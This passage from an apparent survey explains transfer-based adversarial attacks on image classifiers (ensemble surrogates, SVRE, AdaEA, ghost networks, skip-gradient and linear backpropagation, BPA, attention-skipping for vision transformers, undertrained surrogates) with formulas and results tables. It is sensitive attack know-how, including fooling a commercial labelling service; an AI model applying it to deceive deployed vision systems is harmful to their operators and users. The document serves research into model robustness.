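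FIA's procedure has a similar problem. If the researchers chose the layer by testing on the target models in the main tables, the published success rates are somewhat higher than an attacker who can't run that test would achieve. The bias is probably small, since they considered only a few layers and the same middle region worked for many target models. An attacker could also avoid it by choosing the layer using a second, held-out model of their own in place of the target.

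ILPD depends much less on the choice of layer. Any of the first eleven positions in the ResNet-50 gave an average success rate above 53%, and the first gave 53.1%, only four points below the main result. This weakens the argument from shared mid-level features, because the first layer has hardly any. If that layer were exactly linear, shrinking the feature shift would be the same as shrinking the perturbation. Much of ILPD's advantage therefore seems to come from computing gradients closer to the clean image, as Li and colleagues' gradient analysis suggests, and not from anything special about the middle of the network.

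## Attacking several surrogates at once

If an adversarial example overfits its surrogate, the textbook remedy is more training data, which here means more surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tried this on ImageNet in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, before most single-surrogate methods existed. Later researchers looked for better ways to combine surrogates and for ways to get them with less computation.

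### The first ensembles on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues used five CNNs (ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 images that all five classified correctly. For each image, they picked a target class far in meaning from the true one. Untargeted examples made on one model fooled the others 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples worked every time on the surrogate, but the other models assigned them the target class at most 4% of the time, and larger perturbations didn't help.

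They then made examples on several models together, expecting that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. For $K$ surrogates, where $p_k(y^t \mid x)$ is the probability that surrogate $k$ gives the target class, they minimised

$$-\log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(y^t \mid x^{adv})\right) + \lambda\, d(x, x^{adv})$$

The weights $w_k$ were equal and added up to one. The last term penalises distance from the original image, but they set $\lambda = 0$ and controlled the size of the change through the optimiser's learning rate. They held out each model in turn and attacked the other four:

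| Held-out model | Target class, best single surrogate (%) | Target class, four surrogates (%) | Any wrong label, untargeted attack on four surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4 | 38 | 100 |
| ResNet-101 | 2 | 43 | 99 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 46 | 98 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 24 | 94 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 11 | 95 |

The targeted attack did best against the ResNets, probably because two of the four surrogates in those tests were also ResNets. None of the surrogates had an architecture close to GoogLeNet's, and it predicted the target class least often.

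These perturbations were large by later standards. The root mean square change per pixel value was about 30 for the targeted ensemble examples and 23 for the single-surrogate ones. Under the usual budget of 16, it cannot exceed 16. The extra distortion probably doesn't explain the gain, since it hadn't helped with one surrogate, but the table gives little evidence of how well the same attack would work within that budget.

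Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. They didn't know its model or training data. Its labels differed from ImageNet's, so they judged the results by eye. Of 100 targeted examples made on VGG-16, 57% received labels irrelevant to the picture and 2% received labels close to the target class. For 100 made on four models at once, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai labelled one picture of rose hips, whose target class was "stupa", as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

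### Why averaging can help

The same experiments showed that the loss gradients of different models are almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero. A small shared part is enough for averaging them to help.

Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part of length 0.3 that all models share and a part of length 1 that belongs to that model alone, with all the parts orthogonal. Two such gradients have a cosine similarity of only 0.08. Averaging $K$ of them keeps the shared part intact and shrinks the individual parts to a combined length of $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the average has this cosine similarity with the shared direction:

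$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 1/K}}$$

This comes to 0.29 for one surrogate, 0.51 for four and 0.92 for 64.

The calculation changes if the surrogates resemble each other. Suppose that half of the squared length of each individual part is common to one family of models, such as networks with the same design. Averaging within that family never removes the common half, so even an unlimited number of models from it reaches only $0.3/\sqrt{0.09 + 0.5} = 0.39$, less than four unrelated models reach. Real gradients are not this tidy, but the example shows how variety among surrogates could matter more than their number.

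### Probabilities, losses or logits

Liu and colleagues averaged the surrogates' probabilities. Dong and colleagues compared this with averaging their losses or their logits. With $J_k$ as the loss and $l_k$ as the logits of surrogate $k$, the three losses for an untargeted attack are

$$-\log\Big(\sum_k w_k\, p_k(y \mid x)\Big), \qquad \sum_k w_k J_k(x, y), \qquad -\log\Big(\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k(x)\Big)_y\Big)$$

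where softmax turns logits into probabilities. They used four ordinary CNNs, made examples on three with MI-FGSM and a budget of 16, and tested them on the fourth. The second column below gives MI-FGSM's result from the best single surrogate in their other experiments.

| Held-out model (%) | Best single surrogate | Losses | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
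| Inception v4 | 62.1 | 72.5 | 77.4 | 81.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.9 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6 | 65.2 | 67.0 | 69.6 |

Averaging logits also did best on every held-out model with FGSM and I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues said only that logits carry finer detail about each model's output. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which an invented case with two classes makes visible. A model's margin is the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class. Model A still classifies the image correctly, with a margin of +4, and models B and C are already fooled, with margins of −2. Differentiating each loss with respect to the three margins shows how the attack divides its effort:

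| Averaging | Share on A | Share on B and C together |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 1% | 99% |
| Probabilities | 8% | 92% |
| Logits | 33% | 67% |

When a model is confident, its loss barely changes with the input, so averaging losses gives almost no weight to the one model that still needs to be fooled. Averaging logits weights all three models equally. This matches the ranking that Dong and colleagues found, though they did not test the explanation.

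In a targeted attack, averaging probabilities has a different drawback. A surrogate that gives the target class almost no probability also gets almost no weight, so the attack can satisfy its objective by fooling only some of the surrogates. Liu and colleagues found that their targeted examples often failed on models inside the ensemble, where success ranged from 63% to 99%. They attributed this to the lack of any term that pushes each model individually. They also computed a separate optimiser update for each model, which probably reduced the imbalance.

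Dong and colleagues next held out an adversarially trained Inception v3 (the four-model version) and averaged the logits of six surrogates to attack it. I-FGSM fooled the held-out model 18.7% of the time and MI-FGSM 40.3%. With one ordinary surrogate, MI-FGSM reached at most 21.7%. Two of the six surrogates were adversarially trained, so the attacker needed robust models similar to the target. The group's winning untargeted entry in the NIPS 2017 contest averaged the logits of eight models, four of them adversarially trained.

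### Correcting for disagreement between surrogates

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, argued that a plain average ignores how much the surrogates' gradients disagree, and that the attack can therefore overfit the ensemble as a whole. Their method, SVRE, adapts a technique for reducing noise in model training. At each step it does the following:

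1. Compute the average gradient $g^{ens}$ of all surrogates at the current image $x_t$.
2. Make a temporary copy $\tilde{x}$ of the image and pick one surrogate $k$ at random.
3. Compute a corrected gradient on the copy:

$$\tilde{g} = \nabla J_k(\tilde{x}, y) - \left(\nabla J_k(x_t, y) - g^{ens}\right)$$

4. Add $\tilde{g}$ to an inner running total and move the copy one step along the total's sign.
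5. Repeat the random pick, correction and move, 16 times in all for four surrogates.
6. Discard the copy, add the inner total to MI-FGSM's usual total, and take one real step from $x_t$.

Suppose the surrogates' average gradient for a pixel is 0.2 and the chosen surrogate's is 0.9. After a few updates to the copy, the chosen surrogate's gradient has fallen to 0.8. Subtracting the initial gap between that surrogate and the average gives a corrected value of $0.8 - (0.9 - 0.2) = 0.1$, which is the original average plus the surrogate's change of −0.1.

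On four ordinary CNNs, each held out in turn as the target, SVRE raised MI-FGSM's average success rate from 84.1% to 93.6%. With all four as surrogates and three adversarially trained models as targets, it raised the rate from 44.0% to 54.2%, and from 67.1% to 84.4% when both attacks used TI. When the base attack already combined SIM, TI and DI, SVRE added only 1.3 points on ordinary models and 3.0 on adversarially trained ones.

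With four surrogates, SVRE computes nine times as many gradients as a plain ensemble attack. Xiong and colleagues therefore gave the plain attack more steps until it used as many gradients as SVRE, and its success on unseen models gradually fell. Extra steps therefore don't explain SVRE's gain, and the decline suggests that an attack can overfit four surrogates much as it overfits one.

As with variance tuning, the variance explanation is less convincing, because a plain ensemble attack uses every surrogate at every step and has no sampling noise to remove. The inner loop does add gradients from up to 16 steps ahead, so this method and variance tuning may work for much the same reason. The control experiment didn't test this, because it used the extra gradients to take more steps instead of computing them at nearby points.

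Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, changed the weights instead. Their method, AdaEA, gives more weight to a surrogate whose gradient also works on the others. Let $s_{k,i}$ be the loss of surrogate $k$ after a trial step along the gradient of surrogate $i$. Then

$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}, \qquad (w_1, \dots, w_K) = \text{softmax}(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K)$$

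The ratio compares a step computed from another surrogate with the step computed from surrogate $k$ itself. With two surrogates, ratios of 0.9 and 0.7, and the usual $\beta = 10$, the weights are 88% and 12%, so a small difference in the ratio makes a large difference in the weights. AdaEA also compares the direction of the surrogates' gradients at each pixel, across the three colour channels, and leaves the pixel unchanged for that step if the directions differ strongly.

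Chen and colleagues used two small CNNs and two small vision transformers as surrogates, with I-FGSM, a budget of 8 and 20 steps. Success rates are averages over eight unseen models, half of them CNNs and half transformers:

| Dataset (%) | Plain average | SVRE | AdaEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6 | 29.4 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.8 | 66.2 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet | 46.4 | 46.4 | 49.4 |

AdaEA's gain was large on CIFAR-10 but only three points on ImageNet. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, either the weights or the filter alone produced most of the gain, which suggests that both address the same problem.

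In this test, SVRE didn't improve the success rate on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 with DI it lowered the rate from 72.4% to 33.5%. Chen and colleagues ran it with four inner steps and called that its default, but Xiong and colleagues used four times the number of surrogates, which would be 16 here. The wrong setting makes the comparison unfair to SVRE, but it probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because fewer inner steps only reduced the gain in Xiong and colleagues' own tests. The surrogates also differed. Xiong and colleagues used only CNNs, whose gradients are closer to each other than to a transformer's.

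### Weaknesses that the surrogates share

The common weakness attack, or CWA, brings the idea of flat maxima to ensembles. According to *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), an example should transfer better if the surrogates' losses are flat around it and if it lies close to a local optimum of each one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, some of whom also worked on CWA, give its objective for a targeted attack as minimising

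$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[J_k(p_k, y^t) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - p_k)^\top H_k\,(x - p_k)\right]$$

Here $p_k$ is the optimum of surrogate $k$ nearest to the image $x$, and $H_k$ is the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the loss there. In one dimension, with a curvature of 4 and a distance of 1, the second term is 2. Cutting the curvature to 1 reduces it to 0.5, and so does halving the distance. CWA aims to reduce the curvature with sharpness aware minimization, a method from model training that favours flat regions. It aims to reduce the distance with a "cosine similarity encourager", which favours steps on which the surrogates' gradients agree.

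The 2024 team tested two versions of CWA in targeted attacks with a budget of 8. The version with momentum succeeded 36% to 69% of the time, depending on the target class and the unseen model. Replacing momentum with SSA, which randomly alters the image's frequencies, raised the success rate to between 58% and 79%. Both versions use CWA, so the comparison measures the benefit of SSA, not CWA.

### Many surrogates from one network

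Training several networks is expensive, and so is running them all at every step. Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, made variants of a single trained network by disturbing its internals at random. In networks without skip connections, they set a random fraction $\Lambda$ of the features to zero before every block and scaled up the rest to compensate. A skip connection carries a layer's input $x_l$ around the layer and adds it to the output $F(x_l)$, and in networks that have them, they multiplied that input by a random factor:

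$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l\, x_l + F(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1 - \Lambda,\ 1 + \Lambda]$$

$\Lambda$ was chosen so that each variant lost about ten percentage points of accuracy. This gave 0.22 for ResNet-50 (factors from 0.78 to 1.22) but only 0.006 for Inception v3. The attack uses a new variant at each step, which takes no more computation than attacking the original network.

With ResNet-50 as the base, a budget of 8 and ten steps of MI-FGSM, the average success rates on eight other models were:

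| Surrogates | Gradients per step | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | 1 | 29.4 |
| One ghost, kept for all steps | 1 | 17.4 |
| Ten ghosts, one per step | 1 | 39.4 |
| Ten ghosts, all at every step | 10 | 44.5 |
| 100 ghosts, ten new ones per step | 10 | 50.6 |

A ghost is a worse surrogate than the original, so the gain comes entirely from using many. Li and colleagues also compared 30 ghosts of one ResNet-50 with three separately trained ResNet-50s, using the same amount of computation. The ghosts averaged 52.5% and the trained networks 46.8%. (The paper's text puts the gap at 6.7 points, but its table gives 5.7.) They concluded that the number of different networks matters more than training them independently. But the trained networks all had the same design, so the test doesn't show how ghosts compare with networks of three different architectures.

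Ghost networks also help when an ensemble combines different architectures. When Li and colleagues attacked five ordinary models and tested the examples on a held-out Inception v4, ghost networks raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 66.6% to 79.2%. Qin and colleagues later improved targeted attacks from a ResNet-50, raising success from 62.8% to 80.7% on VGG-16 and from 10.9% to 24.9% on Inception v3.

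*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) argues that ghosts improve transfer because disturbing the network weakens the interactions within the perturbation, so the attack relies less on changes that work only in combination. This explanation is compatible with treating ghosts as an ensemble, because a combination that depends on one network's exact internals would also be unlikely to work on a different ghost.

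Other groups changed the network's weights instead of its features. LGV, or large geometric vicinity, which Gubri and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from an ordinary trained network and continues training it with a high, constant learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{m+1} = \theta_m - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_m)$$

Training normally lowers the learning rate so that the weights settle. LGV (Large Geometric Vicinity) instead uses a high rate, which keeps the weights moving, and saves copies of them along the way to use as surrogates.

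The Bayesian approach, as Gu and colleagues describe it, treats the weights as uncertain and works with a probability distribution over them. The attacker draws $M$ sets of weights from it and maximises the average loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} J\left(f_{\theta_m}(x + \delta),\, y\right), \qquad \theta_m \sim q(\theta)$$

In a 2023 version from the ILPD group, $q$ is a Gaussian distribution centred on a trained network, which can be fine-tuned first to make it a better centre. As in LGV, the surrogates all share one architecture. In terms of the toy calculation, they can average out the quirks of one set of weights but not those of the architecture.

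### Variety and number

The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues is the largest test of number. They collected 64 ImageNet models, including old CNNs and vision transformers, and made targeted examples on random groups of 1 to 64 with a budget of 8 and 40 steps. The success rate on unseen models roughly followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log K + C$$

so each doubling of $K$ added about the same number of points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 helped about as much as going from one to two, but required 32 extra models instead of one. Success also rose against defended models, by more than 20 points for adversarially trained networks and more than 30 for the cleaning defence DiffPure. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since success stops at 100%. In their untargeted test, they had to cut the budget to 2 to avoid reaching that ceiling too soon.

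The straight-line trend appeared only with attacks such as SVRE and CWA. MI-FGSM also improved with more surrogates, but by less. The researchers attributed this to conflicting gradients, which cancel until the attack stalls. Small gradients alone shouldn't stall a sign-based attack, though, so a more plausible problem is that the sign of a nearly cancelled average is unreliable.

Attacking 64 models for 40 steps takes at least 2,560 gradients per image. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) proposes a selective ensemble attack meant to give the benefit of many surrogates without the extra computation.

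The scaling experiment can't separate number from variety, because a larger random group usually contains more kinds of model and is more likely to include a relative of the target. Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with small, chosen groups are more informative. These are the average success rates of the plain ensemble attack on three unseen CNNs and three unseen transformers:

| Surrogates | CNNs (%) | Transformers (%) |
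|---|---|---|
| Three CNNs | 50.9 | 10.8 |
| The same three CNNs and one transformer | 57.3 | 22.5 |
| Three transformers | 36.7 | 69.8 |
| The same three transformers and one CNN | 43.8 | 54.5 |
| Two CNNs and two transformers | 31.6 | 24.4 |

Adding one transformer to three CNN surrogates doubled success on transformers, but adding one CNN to three transformers cut it by 15 points, so an extra surrogate can make an attack less successful. Two CNNs and two transformers together did worse than the three transformers alone on both CNN and transformer targets.

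Similarities between surrogate and target architectures explain some of these differences. The three transformers included a small Swin, and their examples fooled a larger Swin 99% of the time. The three CNNs included a BiT-50, a variant of ResNet-50, and their examples fooled the related BiT-101 68% of the time, compared with 28% for the transformers. On the other two CNN targets, the transformers did almost as well as the CNNs (52.7% against 52.9%, and 29.4% against 31.7%). An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would therefore do better with three transformers than with three CNNs, at least among these models.

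How much an extra surrogate weakens an attack also depends on how the attack combines its surrogates. With AdaEA's weights and filter, adding the CNN to the three transformers left the success rate on transformers at about 73% and raised the rate on CNNs from 36.5% to 49.7%.

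## Altering and training the surrogate

Ghost networks and LGV make many surrogates out of one network, but an attacker can also try to improve a single surrogate. Some methods change only how the attack computes gradients through the trained network. Others train a network specially for the attack, which often makes it a worse classifier but gives it gradients that transfer better.

### Gradients through skip connections

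A network computes class scores in a forward pass, from the pixels through each layer. Backpropagation runs in the opposite direction, starting with the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores and multiplying it by the derivative of each layer in turn. The product at the pixels is the gradient that the attack uses. An attacker who runs this calculation on their own machine can change any of these derivatives, which changes the direction of the attack without changing the surrogate's outputs.

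Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, changed the factors that come from residual blocks, the units that make up a ResNet. Each block computes $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$, where the residual module $f$ is a short stack of convolutional layers and the skip connection carries $z_i$ past it unchanged. The derivative of a block is therefore $1 + f'$, with the 1 coming from the skip connection. For three blocks in a row, the chain rule gives

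$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_3}\,(1 + f_3')(1 + f_2')(1 + f_1')$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each route back through the blocks. The term 1 is the route that uses only skip connections, and $f_3' f_2' f_1'$ is the route through all three modules. Wu and colleagues' skip gradient method, SGM, multiplies each module's derivative by a decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

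$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_3}\,(1 + \gamma f_3')(1 + \gamma f_2')(1 + \gamma f_1')$$

A route through one module shrinks by $\gamma$, a route through two by $\gamma^2$, and a route through three by $\gamma^3$. Here is an invented case that uses single numbers in place of matrices, with $f_1' = 0.4$, $f_2' = -1.6$, $f_3' = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$:

| Routes | Ordinary gradient | SGM |
|---|---|---|
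| Skip connections only | 1 | 1 |
| Through one module (three routes) | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Through two modules (three routes) | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Through all three modules | −0.512 | −0.064 |
| Total | −1.512 | +0.336 |

The total changes sign, so a sign-based attack would move the pixel the opposite way. The change needs no extra gradients.

In a first experiment with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, Wu and colleagues made the gradient bypass the last two residual modules completely, which raised the success rate on VGG-19 from 52.5% to 62.1%. They then tested SGM with a budget of 16 on 5,000 ImageNet images, using PGD as the base attack. PGD, or projected gradient descent, is a close relative of I-FGSM that allows larger steps. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and $\gamma = 0.2$, the success rates were:

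| Target model (%) | PGD | MI-FGSM | DI | SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 45.0 | 65.4 | 74.0 | 79.9 |
| SENet-154 | 29.4 | 53.1 | 57.5 | 61.8 |
| Inception v3 | 26.6 | 50.2 | 54.0 | 57.2 |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 (three-model version) | 12.5 | 24.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 |

TI did better than SGM on the last model, with a success rate of 45.4%, and the two together reached 52.6%. Adding SGM to momentum and DI together also helped. When the surrogate was DenseNet-201, another network with many skip connections, this raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 76.7% to 85.7%.

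The attacker has to choose $\gamma$ without access to the target model. Wu and colleagues found that the best value depended mainly on the surrogate and was about 0.5 for DenseNets and 0.2 for ResNets. An attacker can therefore tune $\gamma$ by attacking a second model of their own. With DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, the value that worked best against VGG-19 also worked best against SENet-154.

"Skip Connections Matter" suggests that skip connections expose low-level information that different networks share, and that a network with more of them is a more effective surrogate. DenseNet-201 has about 30 times as many as ResNet-152, and the skip gradient method (SGM) raised its success rate against Inception v3 from 36.0% to 65.5%. With the small ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the rate rose only from 23.2% to 28.9%. The number of skip connections doesn't fully explain the results, though. ResNet-34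 reached 43.4% with SGM, ahead of the much deeper ResNet-101 at 38.4%, so the trend holds only among networks with the same kind of block.

### Ignoring the ReLUs

Most CNNs apply a ReLU after each layer, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its derivative is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one, so in the backward pass it blocks the gradient at every unit whose input was negative.

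In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) started from the earlier hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples transfer because networks are nearly linear. If so, a more linear surrogate should produce examples that transfer better. To test this, they removed every ReLU from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. I-FGSM examples from the altered network fooled a wide ResNet 76.7% of the time, up from 64.3% with the original network, even though removing the ReLUs had reduced the surrogate's accuracy. Retraining the altered network for a while raised the rate to 91.4%, but retraining it for longer lowered the rate again.

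Their method, linear backpropagation (LinBP), gets nearly the same effect without retraining. It keeps the ReLUs in the forward pass, so the surrogate classifies as well as before, and ignores them in the backward pass. LinBP reached 91.6% on the wide ResNet. The attack normally treats only the later layers this way, and *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (2021) includes this restriction in its general formula. For a ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues applied LinBP to the last eight blocks.

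Residual blocks need a correction. With ordinary backpropagation, the derivative of a block is $1 + W_i M_i W_{i+1}$, where the $W$s are the weights of its layers and $M_i$ is a table of ones and zeros that records which ReLUs were on. Deleting $M_i$ makes the module's part larger and so gives the skip connection a smaller share, the reverse of what SGM does. Guo and colleagues therefore use

$$1 + \alpha_i\, W_i W_{i+1}$$

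and set $\alpha_i$ so that the module's part is as large as it was before the deletion.

On ImageNet, they made examples on a ResNet-50 with I-FGSM, in 300 steps with a budget of about 13. The average success rates on five unseen CNNs were:

| Attack | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 38.6 |
| SGM | 52.1 |
| TAP | 64.1 |
| ILA | 67.8 |
| LinBP | 75.5 |
| LinBP with SGM | 78.9 |
| LinBP with ILA | 83.6 |
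| LinBP with SGM and ILA | 84.7 |

SGM had its best decay factor here, so poor tuning doesn't explain the gap between it and LinBP. The 300 steps may have mattered more, because they give an attack plenty of time to overfit. In another group's ten-step tests, the two methods were much closer.

LinBP and SGM both depart from the surrogate's true gradient, yet both can make a one-step attack stronger on the surrogate itself. With a budget of about 8, LinBP raised FGSM's success on the VGG-19 surrogate from 66.7% to 92.5%. SGM also improved FGSM on every network Wu and colleagues tried, except at very small budgets. The true gradient is the best direction only for a tiny step, and FGSM takes a large one. A cruder gradient that ignores which ReLUs are on at the starting point may work better over that distance. This would help on both the surrogate and other models, whether or not those models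 are nearly linear.

### Repairing the gradient more carefully

Wang, Tong and He (2023), in *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, explained LinBP's success differently. They argued that ReLUs truncate the gradient by setting many of its entries to zero, which cuts the link between the loss and the pixels. Max-pooling layers do the same because they keep only the largest number in each small window. With two-by-two windows, three quarters of the entries in the layer's derivative are zero.

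They tested this by randomly adding and removing zeros in the backward pass of a ResNet-50. Adding zeros to the gradient between two stages lowered the success rate, but this is weak evidence, since deleting random parts of any useful gradient should lower it. Replacing zeros with ones is a better test. For ReLUs, success kept rising until every entry was one, which is LinBP. For the max-pooling layer, success peaked with about 30% of the zeros replaced and then declined, so a good replacement has to depend on the layer's input values.

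Their backward propagation attack, BPA, makes two substitutions and leaves the forward pass alone. In place of a ReLU's derivative it uses that of SiLU, a smooth function of similar shape:

$$\sigma(z)\left(1 + z\,(1 - \sigma(z))\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

In a max-pooling window $w$, it shares the gradient among all the entries and gives larger entries more, in the proportions

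$$\frac{e^{t z_j}}{\sum_{v \in w} e^{t v}}$$

where the setting $t$ is 10 for ResNet-50. At $t = 0$ every entry would get an equal share, and a very large $t$ would bring back ordinary max-pooling.

An invented pixel that feeds three ReLUs shows how the approaches differ. The second column gives the gradient that arrives from the layers above, and the last three give the factor by which each method multiplies it:

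| Input to the ReLU | Gradient from above | Ordinary | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 |
| −0.1 | −0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| −3 | +0.7 | 0 | 1 | −0.09 |
| Pixel's gradient | | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.09 |

The second unit is off, but a slight change to the image would switch it on, so its gradient should get some weight. The third is so far below zero that a small perturbation probably won't switch it on. Ordinary backpropagation gives both gradients zero weight and LinBP gives both full weight, whereas BPA gives about half weight to the second and almost none to the third.

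Wang, Tong and He compared the methods on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8 and ten steps. These are success rates on Inception v3:

| Base attack (%) | Unchanged | Ghost networks | SGM | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16.3 | 17.7 | 23.7 | 27.2 | 35.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 26.2 | 29.8 | 33.8 | 35.9 | 47.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 42.7 | 47.8 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 55.0 |
| SSA | 35.8 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 48.5 | 51.4 |

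BPA did best in every comparison, but its lead was smaller when the base attack already averaged over many copies of the image. Across nine target models, it beat the next-best method by 11.2 points with MI-FGSM but by only 2.3 with SSA. Averaging over noisy copies also captures the influence of units that are close to switching on, so the two techniques probably have some of the same effect.

Changing only ResNet-50's single max-pooling layer raised MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 from 26.2% to 34.2%, and changing only the ReLUs raised it to 41.5%. BPA combined with SGM reached 56.0%, so shrinking the residual branch still helps after BPA's changes.

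### Vision transformers

BPA depends on ReLUs and max-pooling, and its inventors warned that it may not carry over directly to vision transformers. The same is true of several older methods. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers then mix the tokens. From a table $Z$ of tokens, an attention layer computes

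$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(ZW^Q)(ZW^K)^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad Z' = A\,(ZW^V)$$

where the $W$s are learned weights and $D$ is a scaling constant. The matrix $A$ holds the attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from every other one.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, noticed that a pixel can affect $Z'$ through the contents that a token passes on, $ZW^V$, and through the weights $A$. They suspected that the effect through $A$ is specific to each network, so their attack, PNA (pay no attention), treats $A$ as a constant in the backward pass. Suppose an output is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1$, a mixture of two tokens with contents 3 and 1. Suppose also that brightening a pixel raises the first token's contents at a rate of 0.2 and shifts weight from the first token to the second at a rate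 of 0.3. The full gradient is $0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.3 \times (3 - 1) = -0.48$, but PNA keeps only the first term, +0.12.

PNA raised average success on other transformers from 27.0% to 42.5%, using ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps of I-FGSM. (The 27.0% comes from the paper's table, but its text gives 29.9%.) Examples transferred better as the gradient bypassed more attention layers.

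The full attack has two more parts. PatchOut applies the perturbation to a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step, and an extra term in the loss rewards perturbations that are large overall. Wei and colleagues compared this combination with older attacks, using four transformers in turn as surrogates. The averages over the unseen models come to:

| Attack (%) | Eight transformers | Four ordinary CNNs | Three adversarially trained CNNs |
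|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 26.2 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| TI | 20.9 | 20.8 | 17.8 |
| Self-ensemble | 32.2 | 15.0 | 7.0 |
| DI | 45.6 | 29.0 | 14.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.1 | 35.6 | 21.5 |
| SGM | 52.3 | 31.7 | 15.6 |
| PNA with PatchOut and the size term | 58.7 | 42.6 | 22.4 |

TI lowered success rates against transformers, which Wei and colleagues attributed to transformers' weaker built-in tolerance for shifted images. But it nearly tripled success against adversarially trained CNNs, even with transformer surrogates, as would be expected if TI works by smoothing the perturbation. SGM was the best of the older attacks on transformers, which also have skip connections. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) restated SGM for a broader class of these connections.

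The last row makes skipping attention look more effective than it is, because that attack also uses the size term, which the older attacks in the table lack. Used alone, the size term raised success on transformers from 27.0% to 37.8% by making the attack use more of its budget. In the same test, PatchOut and the size term together reached 48.8% without PNA and 59.2% with it. So PNA added about ten points, which is still a good gain for deleting part of a calculation.

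Naseer and colleagues, in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021), built several classifiers from one transformer. Many transformers process a class token alongside the patches, and a final layer, the classification head, predicts the label from that token. As Wei and colleagues describe the method, it applies the same head to the class token after every layer, giving one classifier per layer, and attacks them all at once. The table lists this method as the self-ensemble. Because the head was trained only on the last layer's token, a second step called token refinement fine-tunes the class tokens to make the earlier classifiers more useful.

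Wei and colleagues tested this method under unfavorable conditions. They left out token refinement because it requires training on ImageNet, and two of their four surrogates, PiT-B and Visformer-S, have few class tokens or none. The low score reflects how many transformers suit the method more than how well it works on those that do.

Token gradient regularisation (TGR) followed in 2023. It is less drastic than PNA, which deletes the attention gradient. TGR suppresses the most extreme token gradients within each layer, which reduces the variation between tokens. The reasoning, similar to that behind momentum and variance tuning, is that an unusually strong signal from one part of one network is likely to be a quirk of that network.

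### Stopping training early

The attacks described so far used surrogates trained to classify well. Miller and Vosoughi (2020) questioned that choice in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*. They trained five kinds of CNN on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), saving copies of each network along the way. They then made adversarial examples on the saved copies and tested them on separately trained networks. The examples that transferred best came from copies saved well before the end of training. When the surrogate and target were both ResNet-18s, the best results came from surrogates saved between epochs 20 and 40.

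The table shows a GoogLeNet's accuracy on adversarial examples made on a ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of about 13. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Without an attack, the GoogLeNet's accuracy was 94.9%.

| Attack | Fully trained surrogate (%) | Undertrained surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 35.4 | 5.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 26.6 | 5.6 |
| MI-FGSM followed by ILA | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| TAP | 28.0 | 17.2 |

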